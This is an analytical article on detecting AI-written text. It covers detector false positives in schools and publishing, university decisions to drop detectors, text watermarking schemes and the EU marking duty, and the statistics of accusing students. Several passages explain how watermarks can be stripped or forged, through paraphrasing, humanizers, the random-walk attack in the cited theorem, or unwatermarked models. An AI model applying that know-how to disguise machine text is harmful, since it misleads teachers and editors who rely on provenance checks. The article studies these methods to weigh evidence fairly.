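American schools use detectors widely. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* cites a national poll in which more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used one in the previous school year. Broward County in Florida, with over 230,000 students, is paying Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years. Shaker Heights in Ohio pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year for 27 teacher licences.

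One of those teachers, John Grady, follows something close to the companies' advice. He runs every essay through GPTZero and, if the score is above 50%, checks the revision history to see how long the student spent writing. He then talks to students who seem to have done very little work. He estimates that about 75% of them admit to using AI, and he lets them rewrite the essay for reduced credit. That figure doesn't measure GPTZero's accuracy, because he questions students only after a second check, and an innocent student might accept such a mild penalty to end the matter.

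Other teachers act on the score alone. Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, lost marks after a detector gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. Taken at face value, that score means she probably had not. After meeting her mother in November 2025, the teacher no longer believed she had used AI. The school district doesn't pay for detection software and advises staff not to rely on it, so the teacher had found the detector independently.

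### Universities that switched detectors off

Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022 and calculated that the detector could have wrongly labelled about 750 of them as machine-written, which implies a false-positive rate of 1%. This was a projection, not a count of real false flags, but it was reasonable because nearly all the papers predated ChatGPT and so were almost certainly written by people. Baylor University made a similar decision that year, largely because of doubts about accuracy, and announced it in *Turnitin AI Expiration*.

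Washington State University repeated the calculation when it cancelled its contract in February 2026. The detector had checked 148,547 pieces of work in autumn 2024, and the university estimated almost 1,485 false flags from a 1% false-positive rate. If that rate is right, the estimate is too high, because it assumes every piece was human-written. If a third had been machine-made, there would have been about 990 false flags. Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection* (2026) lists six other large research universities that had banned such software in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State. The university kept Turnitin's plagiarism checker. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records complaints that the detector disappeared mid-semester with very little warning.

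The University of Waterloo in Canada turned off its AI detector in September 2025. *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (University of Waterloo, 2025) cites unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English. Mashabane surveyed nine South African universities in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026). Some had dropped detectors, one had never adopted them, and many said a detector's score could not be conclusive evidence.

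Several recent departures have little to do with false accusations. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) attributes its decision to new contract terms. Southampton is leaving Turnitin altogether over the alleged use of students' work to train AI, which Turnitin denies, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have also decided not to renew. University College London was reviewing its use by November, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). The number of universities that have left Turnitin is therefore a poor measure of how many distrust its detector.

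### Accusations that failed

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. Some students waited six months with "results withheld" on their transcripts while applying for jobs. In its guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, the university had told staff to use Turnitin's indicator with caution. RNZ (2025) reports that the university had known of problems with the detector for more than a year before abandoning it in March 2025, and that students were still complaining about AI accusations afterwards.

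At Washington State, a third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because a detector's score was the only evidence.

Both figures are shares of accusations, so neither is a false-positive rate, which would be a share of honest assignments. They also don't show what share of accused students were innocent, because a panel may clear a student who cheated if the evidence is thin, and an innocent student may fail to prove it. NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating* reports that students at the Australian university had to prove their innocence, so a finding that stood was weak confirmation of the detector. These records don't identify wrongful findings that were never overturned, just as museum records don't identify undiscovered forgeries.

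Accusations reversed outside court show what evidence persuades a panel. In *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI*, Sokol (2023) describes a client at a London university whose essay received zero after Turnitin scored it as 64% AI-generated. A forensic linguist compared the essay with her other writing and reported that the similarities were 178 times more probable if she had written it than if she had not. The university dropped the case. Her parents had spent about £2,500, even at a reduced rate. The ratio depends on which alternative authors the linguist considered, and a chatbot that had imitated her earlier work would be harder to rule out than a typical stranger.

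An American law student overcame a similar charge by showing drafts and instructor feedback from eight weeks of work. A senior at the University at Buffalo also cleared herself after Turnitin flagged three of her assignments. Buffalo says instructors must have evidence besides the detector's score. A student at the University of Melbourne told the student union, UMSU, that someone at the hearing admitted the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation the following week. Most such accounts come from the accused or their lawyers, and students who were rightly caught have little reason to publicise their cases.

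### Editors and writers

Editors face the same uncertainty but can reject a text without proving anything. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when a flood of machine-made stories forced it to stop accepting work temporarily. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation." He doesn't screen submissions with detectors himself, but he said some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results.

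Pangram has become the best-known detector in these disputes. NPR describes a June 2026 comparison of four detectors in which Pangram did best. It identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine text and in 37 of 40 machine texts that a person had rewritten. These figures do not measure how often it wrongly flags text written entirely by a person.

Even a quiet rejection can harm a writer. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it all herself and believes the result is why she lost the job. The client says she chose another writer for experience and fit. Outsiders can't verify who wrote the sample or why McGraw wasn't hired.

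Public accusations do more damage. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the web study came out. The Authors Guild has compared the atmosphere to a witch hunt. ProudlyHuman is a company that certifies human work, partly by running several detectors. When a text fails, it tells the author only that it could not confirm a person wrote it.

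Honest writers have begun to adapt to detectors too, which makes it harder to estimate false positives from old texts. McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, and sometimes leaves out commas so that her prose looks less regular. Ostovitz runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites any sentences they mark as possibly AI, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

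## Provenance: watermarks, stored outputs and drafts

Ostovitz rewrites her own sentences because a detector analyzes only her wording. A reliable record of where her essay came from would not depend on her style. Art dealers rely on provenance for the same reason, but provenance records can be forged, and one of Britain's largest art frauds succeeded because the seller forged them.

### John Drewe's archive records

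In the mid-1980s John Myatt, an English painter short of money, advertised "genuine fakes" from £150 in the magazine *Private Eye*. One customer, John Drewe, sold a picture as authentic and recruited Myatt. Over about a decade Myatt painted some 200 works in the styles of artists such as Alberto Giacometti and Ben Nicholson, and Drewe made about £1.8 million.

Myatt often used household emulsion paint, which a laboratory could have identified. Drewe concentrated on faking the paintings' provenance. He posed as a researcher and donor to gain access to London archives, including the Tate Gallery's, and planted false records of Myatt's pictures there. Careful buyers who checked the archives found those records. A court convicted both men in 1999, but police recovered fewer than half of the paintings.

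A catalogue entry is strong evidence that a painting is genuine only if a fake is unlikely to have one. Once Drewe could add entries himself, his fakes were as likely as genuine pictures to have them, so the likelihood ratio of an entry fell towards 1. The value of records showing how someone produced a text also depends on who could have altered them.

### How a text watermark works

The operator of a language model can leave a record in the words themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a version that is easy to follow. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the software does the following before each one:

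1. It combines a secret key with the preceding text to set a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the model's score for every green token, and the model then chooses as usual.

The lists change at every position, so "grey" may be green in one sentence and red in the next, and readers see no obviously overused words. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list and T is the number of tokens, the test statistic is:

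**z = (green tokens − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))**

In a 200-word passage, with each word treated as one token and half the vocabulary on the green list, a person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 140, z is 40 ÷ 7.1, or about 5.7. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* considers a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000. A passage of this length needs at least 129 green words to exceed it.

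The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the watermark makes the model choose green words 70% of the time and that each list of green words depends only on the preceding word.

| 200-word passage | Green words expected | Chance of at least 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 100 | 0.003% |
| Written by the watermarked model | 140 | 96% |
| The same, after someone replaces a quarter of the words | 123 | 20% |

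The likelihood ratio of a detected watermark is therefore about 32,000, compared with 19 for the imaginary detector described earlier. Even if only 1% of essays carried the watermark, the odds that a flag was right would be over 300 to 1. In a 100-word passage, though, the same threshold would catch only about 46% of watermarked text.

The false-positive rate in this example is calculated from the random lists rather than from a sample of human writing, so in principle a student who writes formal or simple prose is no more likely to be flagged than anyone else. The calculation is less exact in practice because the same coincidence can be counted several times when a phrase is repeated. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) warn in *Watermarking* that length, language and topic can still affect the scores.

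They also give a formula for how much of the signal survives editing. If someone replaces each word with probability *d*, and each list depends on the previous *h* words, the share of positions that keep their signal is (1 − *d*) raised to the power *h* + 1. With four previous words, changing one word in 20 leaves 77% of the signal, and changing one in four leaves 24%. Because the detector cannot identify which positions survived, in the second case it would need about 18 times as much text to regain the same confidence.

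### Google's trial

Google's SynthID-Text instead draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and uses the key to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Suppose the model is completing "The weather today was cold and…" and gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each. If the software draws two candidates, they will be the same word half the time, and the key has no effect. Otherwise, the software uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate a value of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher value wins.

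When the candidates differ, the winner's value is 1 three-quarters of the time. Across all draws the average is 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text, and the detector looks for this excess. Over many contexts, "overcast" and "grey" still appear equally often. If only one word is possible, the average stays at 0.5, so there is no signal. More rounds of the tournament can strengthen the signal.

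Google tested how watermarking affects quality using about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). This is good evidence that a company can watermark ordinary chatbot answers without annoying its users, but the test did not measure how many disguised essays the watermark would catch.

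Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, note that Google ran the trial itself and published only aggregate results. They tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models. In prose, the watermark changed the output no more than a different random seed did. In code, where there is often only one correct choice, detection was close to chance.

### The European marking duty

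Companies had little reason to watermark text until the European Union required it. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The requirement does not cover standard editing that leaves the user's material substantially unchanged, or certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

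The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Text in circulation before August does not need a mark, according to another firm, Cobalt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray.

About 190 organisations had signed the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice by August. According to Delbianco and colleagues, signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Their simulation suggests that passages of about this length may be too short for a firm conclusion once someone has edited them.

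The Code doesn't guarantee that a teacher can check an essay. Providers may restrict access to their text detectors while results remain unreliable, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can still use them. The duty applies to providers, so it doesn't require a student to disclose anything.

### What companies have deployed

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic began in August 2026 with new Claude models and has since added older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the marks apply worldwide, though six of the older models may not carry them reliably if a developer changes certain sampling settings. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and educational organisations are among those that can request access.

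OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers elsewhere can switch the watermark on for select models, but it is not a worldwide default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own results. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, and changing 25% of the words cut the detection rate to 17%.

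At that threshold, a flag on a 200-token passage has a likelihood ratio of 80, far below the 32,000 in the worked example, so a university that uses a watermark detector needs to know the detector's threshold. Each company uses its own key, so checking for several companies' watermarks requires several detectors, and their false positives add up.

Outsiders can't easily verify any of this. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key, using carefully designed prompts, but could not settle whether it was there. A published test failed in all ten initial configurations on a model that Anthropic says it watermarks. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, and an unwatermarked model from another family showed a pattern of about the same size.

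*VOW* (2026) points out that a watermark with a secret key can be detected only by someone who has the key, so letting others check text means running a service that answers their queries. Some schemes insert the mark with a secret key and detect it with a public one, but they often need hundreds of tokens.

### Presence and absence

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's model chose some of the words, but much weaker evidence of cheating. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark.

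It is less clear whether proofreading with Claude leaves a detectable watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by humans could acquire the mark if someone used Claude to clean them up. Two days later, Anthropic said that a few corrections might leave too little signal to detect. Both can be true, since detection depends on how many words Claude changes and how long the text is.

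Watermarks can also be forged. The European Commission's (2026) study of ways to mark text counts how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of a method's reliability. Someone who worked out enough of the favoured word choices could write text that appeared to come from the model. A cruder method, which needs no such knowledge, is to have a watermarked model reword somebody's honest essay and then report the new version as the original. As with Drewe's paintings, an investigator would need to know who had held the file.

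The absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The writer may have used an unmarked model, or a humanizer may have replaced the marked words. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer also controls how it chooses words, so they can leave the watermark out. Suppose that 60% of machine-made essays come from watermarked models and half of those still carry a detectable mark at submission. The detector will find nothing in 70% of machine-made essays and in nearly all human ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then about 0.7, which lowers a 50% chance of machine authorship only to 41%. For students who choose a model to avoid a watermark, the ratio will be closer to 1.

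### The theorem against strong watermarks

A better watermark might survive more editing, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that none can survive every change that preserves quality, given certain assumptions. The attacker does not need the key, but must be able to:

- check how well a text answers the original request
- make small random changes that have at least some fixed chance of producing another good answer

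*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the theorem with its other conditions. A series of small changes must be able to lead from any sufficiently good answer to any other, without getting trapped in a cycle. The detector must also have a low false-positive rate.

The attacker changes the text slightly, keeps the change if the quality holds up, and repeats. After enough steps, the text barely depends on its starting point and is close to a random choice from all the good answers. Most good answers cannot carry the watermark, because the detector would then flag many that came from people or unmarked models. For example, an essay of 50 sentences, each with ten equally good wordings, has 10⁵⁰ versions, and a detector with few false positives can flag only a tiny share of them. An attacker who keeps changing the essay for long enough will almost certainly reach a version that the detector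 doesn't flag.

The theorem does not guarantee that this will be quick or inexpensive, because the required number of steps may be very large. A program that judges quality badly may also accept changes that ruin the essay. *Sandcastles in the Storm* calculates that aiming for a result of median quality can cut the attacker's chance of success to about half its maximum. Delbianco and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make every deployed watermark useless.

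A student who wants to remove a watermark can ask a model that doesn't watermark its output to rewrite the essay in a single pass. Many students won't bother, and a watermark can still catch those who paste in an answer unchanged.

### Searching stored outputs

An operator can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies for a match to a suspect text. Krishna and colleagues proposed this as a defence against their own paraphraser, DIPPER. The search compares meaning as well as wording, so it can find a reworded response. In their tests on a database of 15 million outputs, the search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts while wrongly matching 1% of human-written texts. Repeated paraphrasing makes the search less effective.

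A larger database makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose a human essay has a one-in-a-trillion chance of closely resembling any given stored response. Against 15 million independent responses, the chance of a false match is about 0.0015%. Against a year of independent responses at ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, it is about 60%. The one-in-a-trillion chance is invented, though the two volumes are not. Thousands of students do answer the same essay question, and many stored responses will cover the same points. To reduce false matches, an operator would have to require a closer match or limit the search, for example to the weeks when the assignment was open.

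Even a correct match can mislead. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to tidy it, the database will contain a near-copy. The stored conversation would show that the student's version came first, but a report of the match alone would not.

Resolving that question means opening private conversations, which is the method's main drawback. People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and their employers, and the operator would have to keep the replies for as long as anyone might want to check them. If users could delete their conversations, people who cheated could delete the evidence. Even a service that answered only "match" or "no match" could reveal private information, since an employer might submit an anonymous complaint to find out whether its writer had used a chatbot. A watermark detector needs no archive of conversations, and OpenAI says its detector does not identify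 users or reveal their prompts.

### Drafts and version histories

Writers can keep records too, and these have already decided some cases. In *Harris*, the revision history showed 52 minutes of work, which counted against the student. The American law student was cleared by eight weeks of drafts and feedback.

If a weak argument in a student's first draft improves after a tutor's comment, that is some evidence that the student did the work. But a model can write a rough draft as easily as a polished one, and can work backwards from a finished essay to invent earlier drafts. Invented drafts would support a false claim of authorship, just as Hofmann used one forgery to support another. Drafts are therefore much better evidence if somebody else received them before the dispute began. An outline that a teacher collected in week three shows what existed then, though a model could have written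 that too.

A version history is harder to invent afterwards because the word processor records the times automatically. It can show whether text appeared gradually or in one block and how long the writer spent on it, but not where the sentences came from. At 40 words a minute, a student can retype a 1,000-word chatbot essay in 25 minutes. The history would probably look unusual, with few pauses and no reordering, but someone who expects the check can add pauses and move text around, and software can do the typing.

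An honest student's draft history can also look suspicious, because the student may write by hand, dictate, or draft in another program and paste in the result. Requiring a continuous record burdens these students most, along with anyone who shares a computer or has an unreliable internet connection. It also lets a teacher read every sentence the student deleted. If a university asks for such records only after an accusation, an honest student's defense depends on what their software happened to save.

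### Oral questioning

A teacher can ask a student to explain the essay, such as why they chose a source or what would change their conclusion. The answers are evidence of understanding, which is often what the assignment was meant to develop, but they are less direct evidence of who wrote the essay. A student can study a machine-written essay before the meeting or rehearse with a chatbot, and on a video call another program could suggest answers. An honest student may have forgotten a paragraph they wrote a month ago.

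Suppose that 90% of students who wrote their essays can explain them, and that 50% of those who submitted machine-written essays can too. Students who submitted machine-written essays would then be five times as likely to fail, a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷ 10. If 10% of the essays were machine-written, a student who failed would still have a 64% chance of having written the essay. Passing would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.56 (50 ÷ 90), so it would reduce suspicion but not remove it. A skilled questioner might do better than these invented rates.

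The rates would also differ between students. Someone who is anxious, has a speech impairment or is working in a second language may write a good essay but struggle to explain it. A teacher who knows that a detector flagged the essay may also mistake hesitation for guilt. Questioning every student, or a random selection, would reduce that problem, but questioning all of them in a course of 200 would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

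Supervised writing avoids most of these difficulties because the teacher sees the student produce the text. It works better for short essays than for dissertations, and it disadvantages students who write slowly or need assistive software.

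## Decision analysis: the cost of false accusation and when to use a detector

Universities can't supervise everything students write, and the evidence they can collect afterwards always leaves some doubt. They have to decide how much doubt to accept before they accuse a student. That decision depends on how much harm it does to accuse an innocent student or miss a guilty one, as well as how often each mistake happens.

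### A rule for accusations

Suppose a panel has considered the evidence and puts the probability that a student cheated at *p*. If the panel accuses the student, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false accusation. If it drops the matter, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of missing a cheat. Accusing does less expected harm when:

**p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false accusation ÷ cost of a miss**

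The left side is the odds of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same condition for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the civil standard that many universities use. A university that expels students on that standard is in effect treating a wrongful expulsion as no worse than failing to catch a cheat.

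The odds of guilt equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before the evidence, so the condition becomes:

**likelihood ratio > (cost of a false accusation ÷ cost of a miss) × prior odds of innocence**

We assume for now that submitting a machine-made essay breaks the rules, and we use a cost ratio of 10 and a detector that catches 90% of these essays. At a base rate of 20%, the prior odds of innocence are 4 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 40 and the false-positive rate must be below 90% ÷ 40, or 2.25%. At a base rate of 5%, the odds are 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 190 and the false-positive rate must be below about 0.47%. The last column of the table shows how much stricter the limit on the false-positive rate becomes if rewriting cuts the detection rate to 20%.

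| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false-positive rate, 90% detection | Highest false-positive rate, 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 0.47% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 40 | 2.25% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 9% | 2% |

The rule minimises total harm, but its weakness is that it puts no limit on the risk to any one honest person. In the bottom row, where half the essays in a class are machine-made, an honest student could face a 9% risk of a false accusation, about 19 times the risk allowed in the top row, only because more classmates cheated. A university that wants to limit the risk to each student has to set that limit separately.

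The cost ratio of 10 comes from the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. *Burden of Proof*, a law article, ridicules such fixed ratios by imagining doctors who use one to decide whether to treat patients. Doctors should weigh how much the treatment would help people who are ill against how much it would harm people who only seem ill. By the same reasoning, a university needs much stronger evidence to expel a student than to ask for a meeting.

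### Risk over a whole degree

If errors are independent, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has a 33% chance of flagging at least one of an honest student's 40 essays (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), and a 6% chance of flagging two or more. A second flag matters where penalties escalate. Adelphi classed Orion Newby's plagiarism workshop as "nondisciplinary", but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Newsday. To keep the risk of any false flag over 40 essays below 1%, a university would need a false-positive rate of about 0.025%, or one honest essay in 4,000.

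Students who cheat repeatedly are also easier to catch. Suppose a university sets its threshold so strictly that the detector catches only 10% of machine-made essays and wrongly flags 0.02% of human ones. A student who submits 40 machine-made essays still has a 98.5% chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 0.8% for an honest student who submits the same number. A university that mainly wants to catch habitual cheats can therefore accept missing most individual machine-made essays, unless those students have a humanizer that works nearly every time.

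These figures change if the errors cluster on the same writers. Suppose the detector still wrongly flags 1% of honest students' essays on average, but flags 9.1% of essays by the one-tenth of honest students whose style resembles a model's and 0.1% of essays by the rest.

| Over 40 honest essays | Everyone at 1% | Nine-tenths of students at 0.1% | One-tenth of students at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
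| At least one flag | 33% | 4% | 98% |
| Two or more flags | 6% | under 0.1% | 89% |
| Average number of flags | 0.4 | 0.04 | 3.6 |

When false flags cluster on the same students, the share of honest students who ever get a flag falls from 33% to about 13%, but one-tenth of all honest students receive 91% of the false flags. A panel may count four flags against one student as four separate pieces of evidence when the detector has only repeated the same mistake.

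Human accusers can repeat a mistake in the same way. *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability* (El-Yaouti, 2026) reports the student's claim that instructors accused her of using AI on at least five essays in one semester because of writing traits linked to her disabilities. If she is right, the later accusations added almost no evidence that she had used AI.

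The admissions data show how hard clustering is to detect. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero's loosest setting wrongly flagged 1.0% of the 2021 essays and 4.7% of that year's applicants. Over five essays, independent errors would result in 4.9% of applicants being flagged, compared with 4.2% under the strong clustering in the table. The observed rate is closer to the rate for independent errors, but the study's margin of error is too wide to rule out strong clustering.

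Garland recommends that, before using a detector, a university test it on confirmed human writing from each group of students and each type of assignment, and then use it only where the error rate is acceptable. To show with 95% confidence that a group's false-positive rate is below 0.47%, the university would need more than 600 of that group's essays, and the detector could not flag any of them. Testing by group could also miss a student whose style is unusual within the group.

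### Adding a second detector

Suppose two independent detectors each catch 90% of machine text and wrongly flag 1% of human text. If the university acts only when both flag an essay, the false-positive rate falls to 0.01% and the detection rate to 81%. The likelihood ratio rises from 90 for one detector to 8,100 for both. If the university acts when either detector flags an essay, it catches 99% of machine text but wrongly flags about 2% of human text, and the ratio falls from 90 to about 50.

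Requiring two flags doesn't help if both detectors make the same mistakes. The benefit depends on how often the second detector flags the human texts that the first wrongly flagged. If it flags half of them, along with 95% of the machine texts that the first caught, its flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The combined ratio is then 171, still short of the 190 needed at a base rate of 5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If one records a man who looks like the defendant, the other will too, so the second recording adds little evidence.

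*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) compares consulting several detectors with asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis. The comparison goes too far, since two detectors made nearly independent errors on old web pages, but the burden is on the university to show that this also holds for its students' essays. Overall agreement between detectors doesn't show whether their errors are independent, because any two detectors that work will tend to agree. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram's and GPTZero's scores were strongly correlated before humanizing (about 0.7), but neither detector flagged any of the 306 older published abstracts, so those abstracts can't show whether the two make the same false accusations.

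A university that accepts a flag from any of several detectors should set one threshold for the whole combination. When Nakajima and Mizuno did this with their 23 detectors, the share of human abstracts wrongly flagged fell from 12% to about 1%. The combination still caught 99.3% of rewrites from the typical model but missed one in six from the newest model.

### What a false accusation costs

The best-documented harms are to students who hired lawyers. Emily, the London student whom Sokol represented, learned that she had a mark of zero, a cap on any reassessment and a recorded offence. The department later said these would apply only if she didn't contest the allegation. She became depressed and had panic attacks. The students' union refused to help because the case had not reached the appeal stage. Without a discount, a full hearing would have cost her parents more than £4,000.

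Newby's family spent six figures on legal costs, his mother told Newsday. The Michigan student says the university blocked her from graduating (The Independent, *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*). Universities face legal costs too, even when they win. Haishan Yang, who lost his case against the University of Minnesota, had sought more than $1.3 million (Plagiarism Today, *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation*, 2025). In *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* (Sever, 2026), a lawyer warns universities that they risk significant liability if they treat a detector's output as conclusive.

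We can't estimate the average harm of an accusation from these cases, because most accused students never sue or talk to a reporter. But the cases suggest that students who can't afford help may fare worse, as Sokol argues.

There is less evidence about wider effects. Northern Illinois University warns teachers that detectors could create distrust and discourage students from taking part, but gives no measurements. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites British surveys in which women worried more than men about false accusations. Such worry harms even students whom no detector flags.

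Some honest writers also make their prose worse to avoid being flagged, as the ghostwriter Sally McGraw did by leaving out commas. Bassett and colleagues predict that students will avoid words on published lists of AI phrases and retreat into rigid, formulaic structures. If they do, they may be flagged more often, because some detectors are most likely to flag formulaic prose.

### What missed cheating costs

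Honest students lose out if classmates get better grades for work they didn't do, and employers learn less from a degree if many graduates earned it that way. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that universities must avoid false accusations. But he also thought it would be "very counterproductive" if students learned that they could use AI, get perfect grades and face no consequences. In a survey cited in the same article, 73% of professors had dealt with integrity problems involving AI, though that figure doesn't measure how much damage those problems did.

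The harm is clearest where places are limited, because an applicant who gains an unfair advantage may displace an honest one. The admissions study shows no sign that honest applicants to that programme lost out overall, since admissions readers seem to have penalised AI use.

Machine-written papers also create more work for readers. The organisers of one track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, argue in NeurIPS (2026) that authors who submit such papers leave volunteer reviewers to do the checking the authors should have done.

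Detection might deter some of this. A ban alone seems to do little. In the admissions study, more than half of the 2025 applicants had a flagged essay despite the programme's ban, which it did not enforce with a detector. This doesn't show that screening would have worked better. If flags fell after a university announced it would use a detector, the cause could be that students had stopped using AI or that they had started using humanizers.

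False accusations also weaken deterrence. If a university punishes 90% of cheats and 1% of honest students, staying honest lowers a student's risk of punishment by 89 percentage points. If a humanizer cuts the share of cheats punished to 9%, the difference is only eight points. Bassett and colleagues argue that detectors mostly catch students who are bad at using AI. If they are right, the remaining risk mainly deters the least skilled cheats.

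### Four uses and the evidence each needs

The harm a mistake does depends on how the university uses the score. The table applies the rule at a base rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, with invented but plausible cost ratios.

| Use | Cost ratio | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating prevalence | None, as nobody is accused | None for any one text | Any accurately known rate well below the detection rate |
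| Selecting texts for closer reading | 0.1 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Opening a conversation | 1 | 19 | 4.7% |
| Imposing a penalty | 10 | 190 | 0.47% |

Estimating prevalence requires only well-measured error rates, and the estimate can still be useful. The admissions programme changed its process in response to the study without having to decide which applicants had cheated.

When a detector is used to pick work for closer reading, staff workload limits the number of flags more tightly than the rule does, because a detector that flags half the class saves no time. The closer reading also has to produce new evidence. *Argus* (2026) describes a tool that sorts programming assignments for review in large courses, and its designers never treat a high score as evidence of misconduct. Staff look at the student's full working history, since a student may score highly just for having programmed before or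 for pasting in code from another editor. For essays, checking the references may be most useful. Bassett and colleagues point out that submitting invented references is itself misconduct, so a panel that finds them doesn't need to prove that AI was involved.

Reading only the flagged students' essays more closely can still be unfair, because teachers will then find invented references only in those students' work. Also checking a random sample of unflagged essays would spread the scrutiny and show how much the detector misses.

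A genuine conversation with a student does little harm. It does much more if the teacher opens with a detector score of 98% and an anxious student confesses to end the meeting. Bassett and colleagues argue that teachers may ask students to explain their work as part of an assessment, and may fail those who refuse. Once the university is investigating misconduct, however, they argue that the student has a right to silence, and that exercising it should not count as evidence.

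A penalty usually requires combining several kinds of evidence. At a base rate of 5%, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the odds of machine authorship only to even. Raising them to 10 to 1 requires independent evidence with a ratio of 10. Failure to explain the essay, which had a ratio of 5 in the earlier example, would raise them only to 5 to 1.

### Could a score ever be enough?

Bassett and colleagues argue that a detector's score can never show that misconduct is more likely than not, because nobody knows the base rate. In their example, a detector catches 90% of machine-made papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If 1% of all papers are machine-made, 47.6% of its flags are correct, but if 30% are machine-made, 97.5% of its flags are correct.

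By these numbers, a panel can sometimes justify using a detector without knowing the exact base rate, as long as it has good reason to think the rate is high enough. A flag from this detector makes machine authorship more likely than not when the base rate is above about 1.1%, and meets the stricter 10-to-1 standard when the rate is above 10%. GPTZero flagged far more than 10% of the 2025 admissions essays at a setting that almost never flagged old ones.

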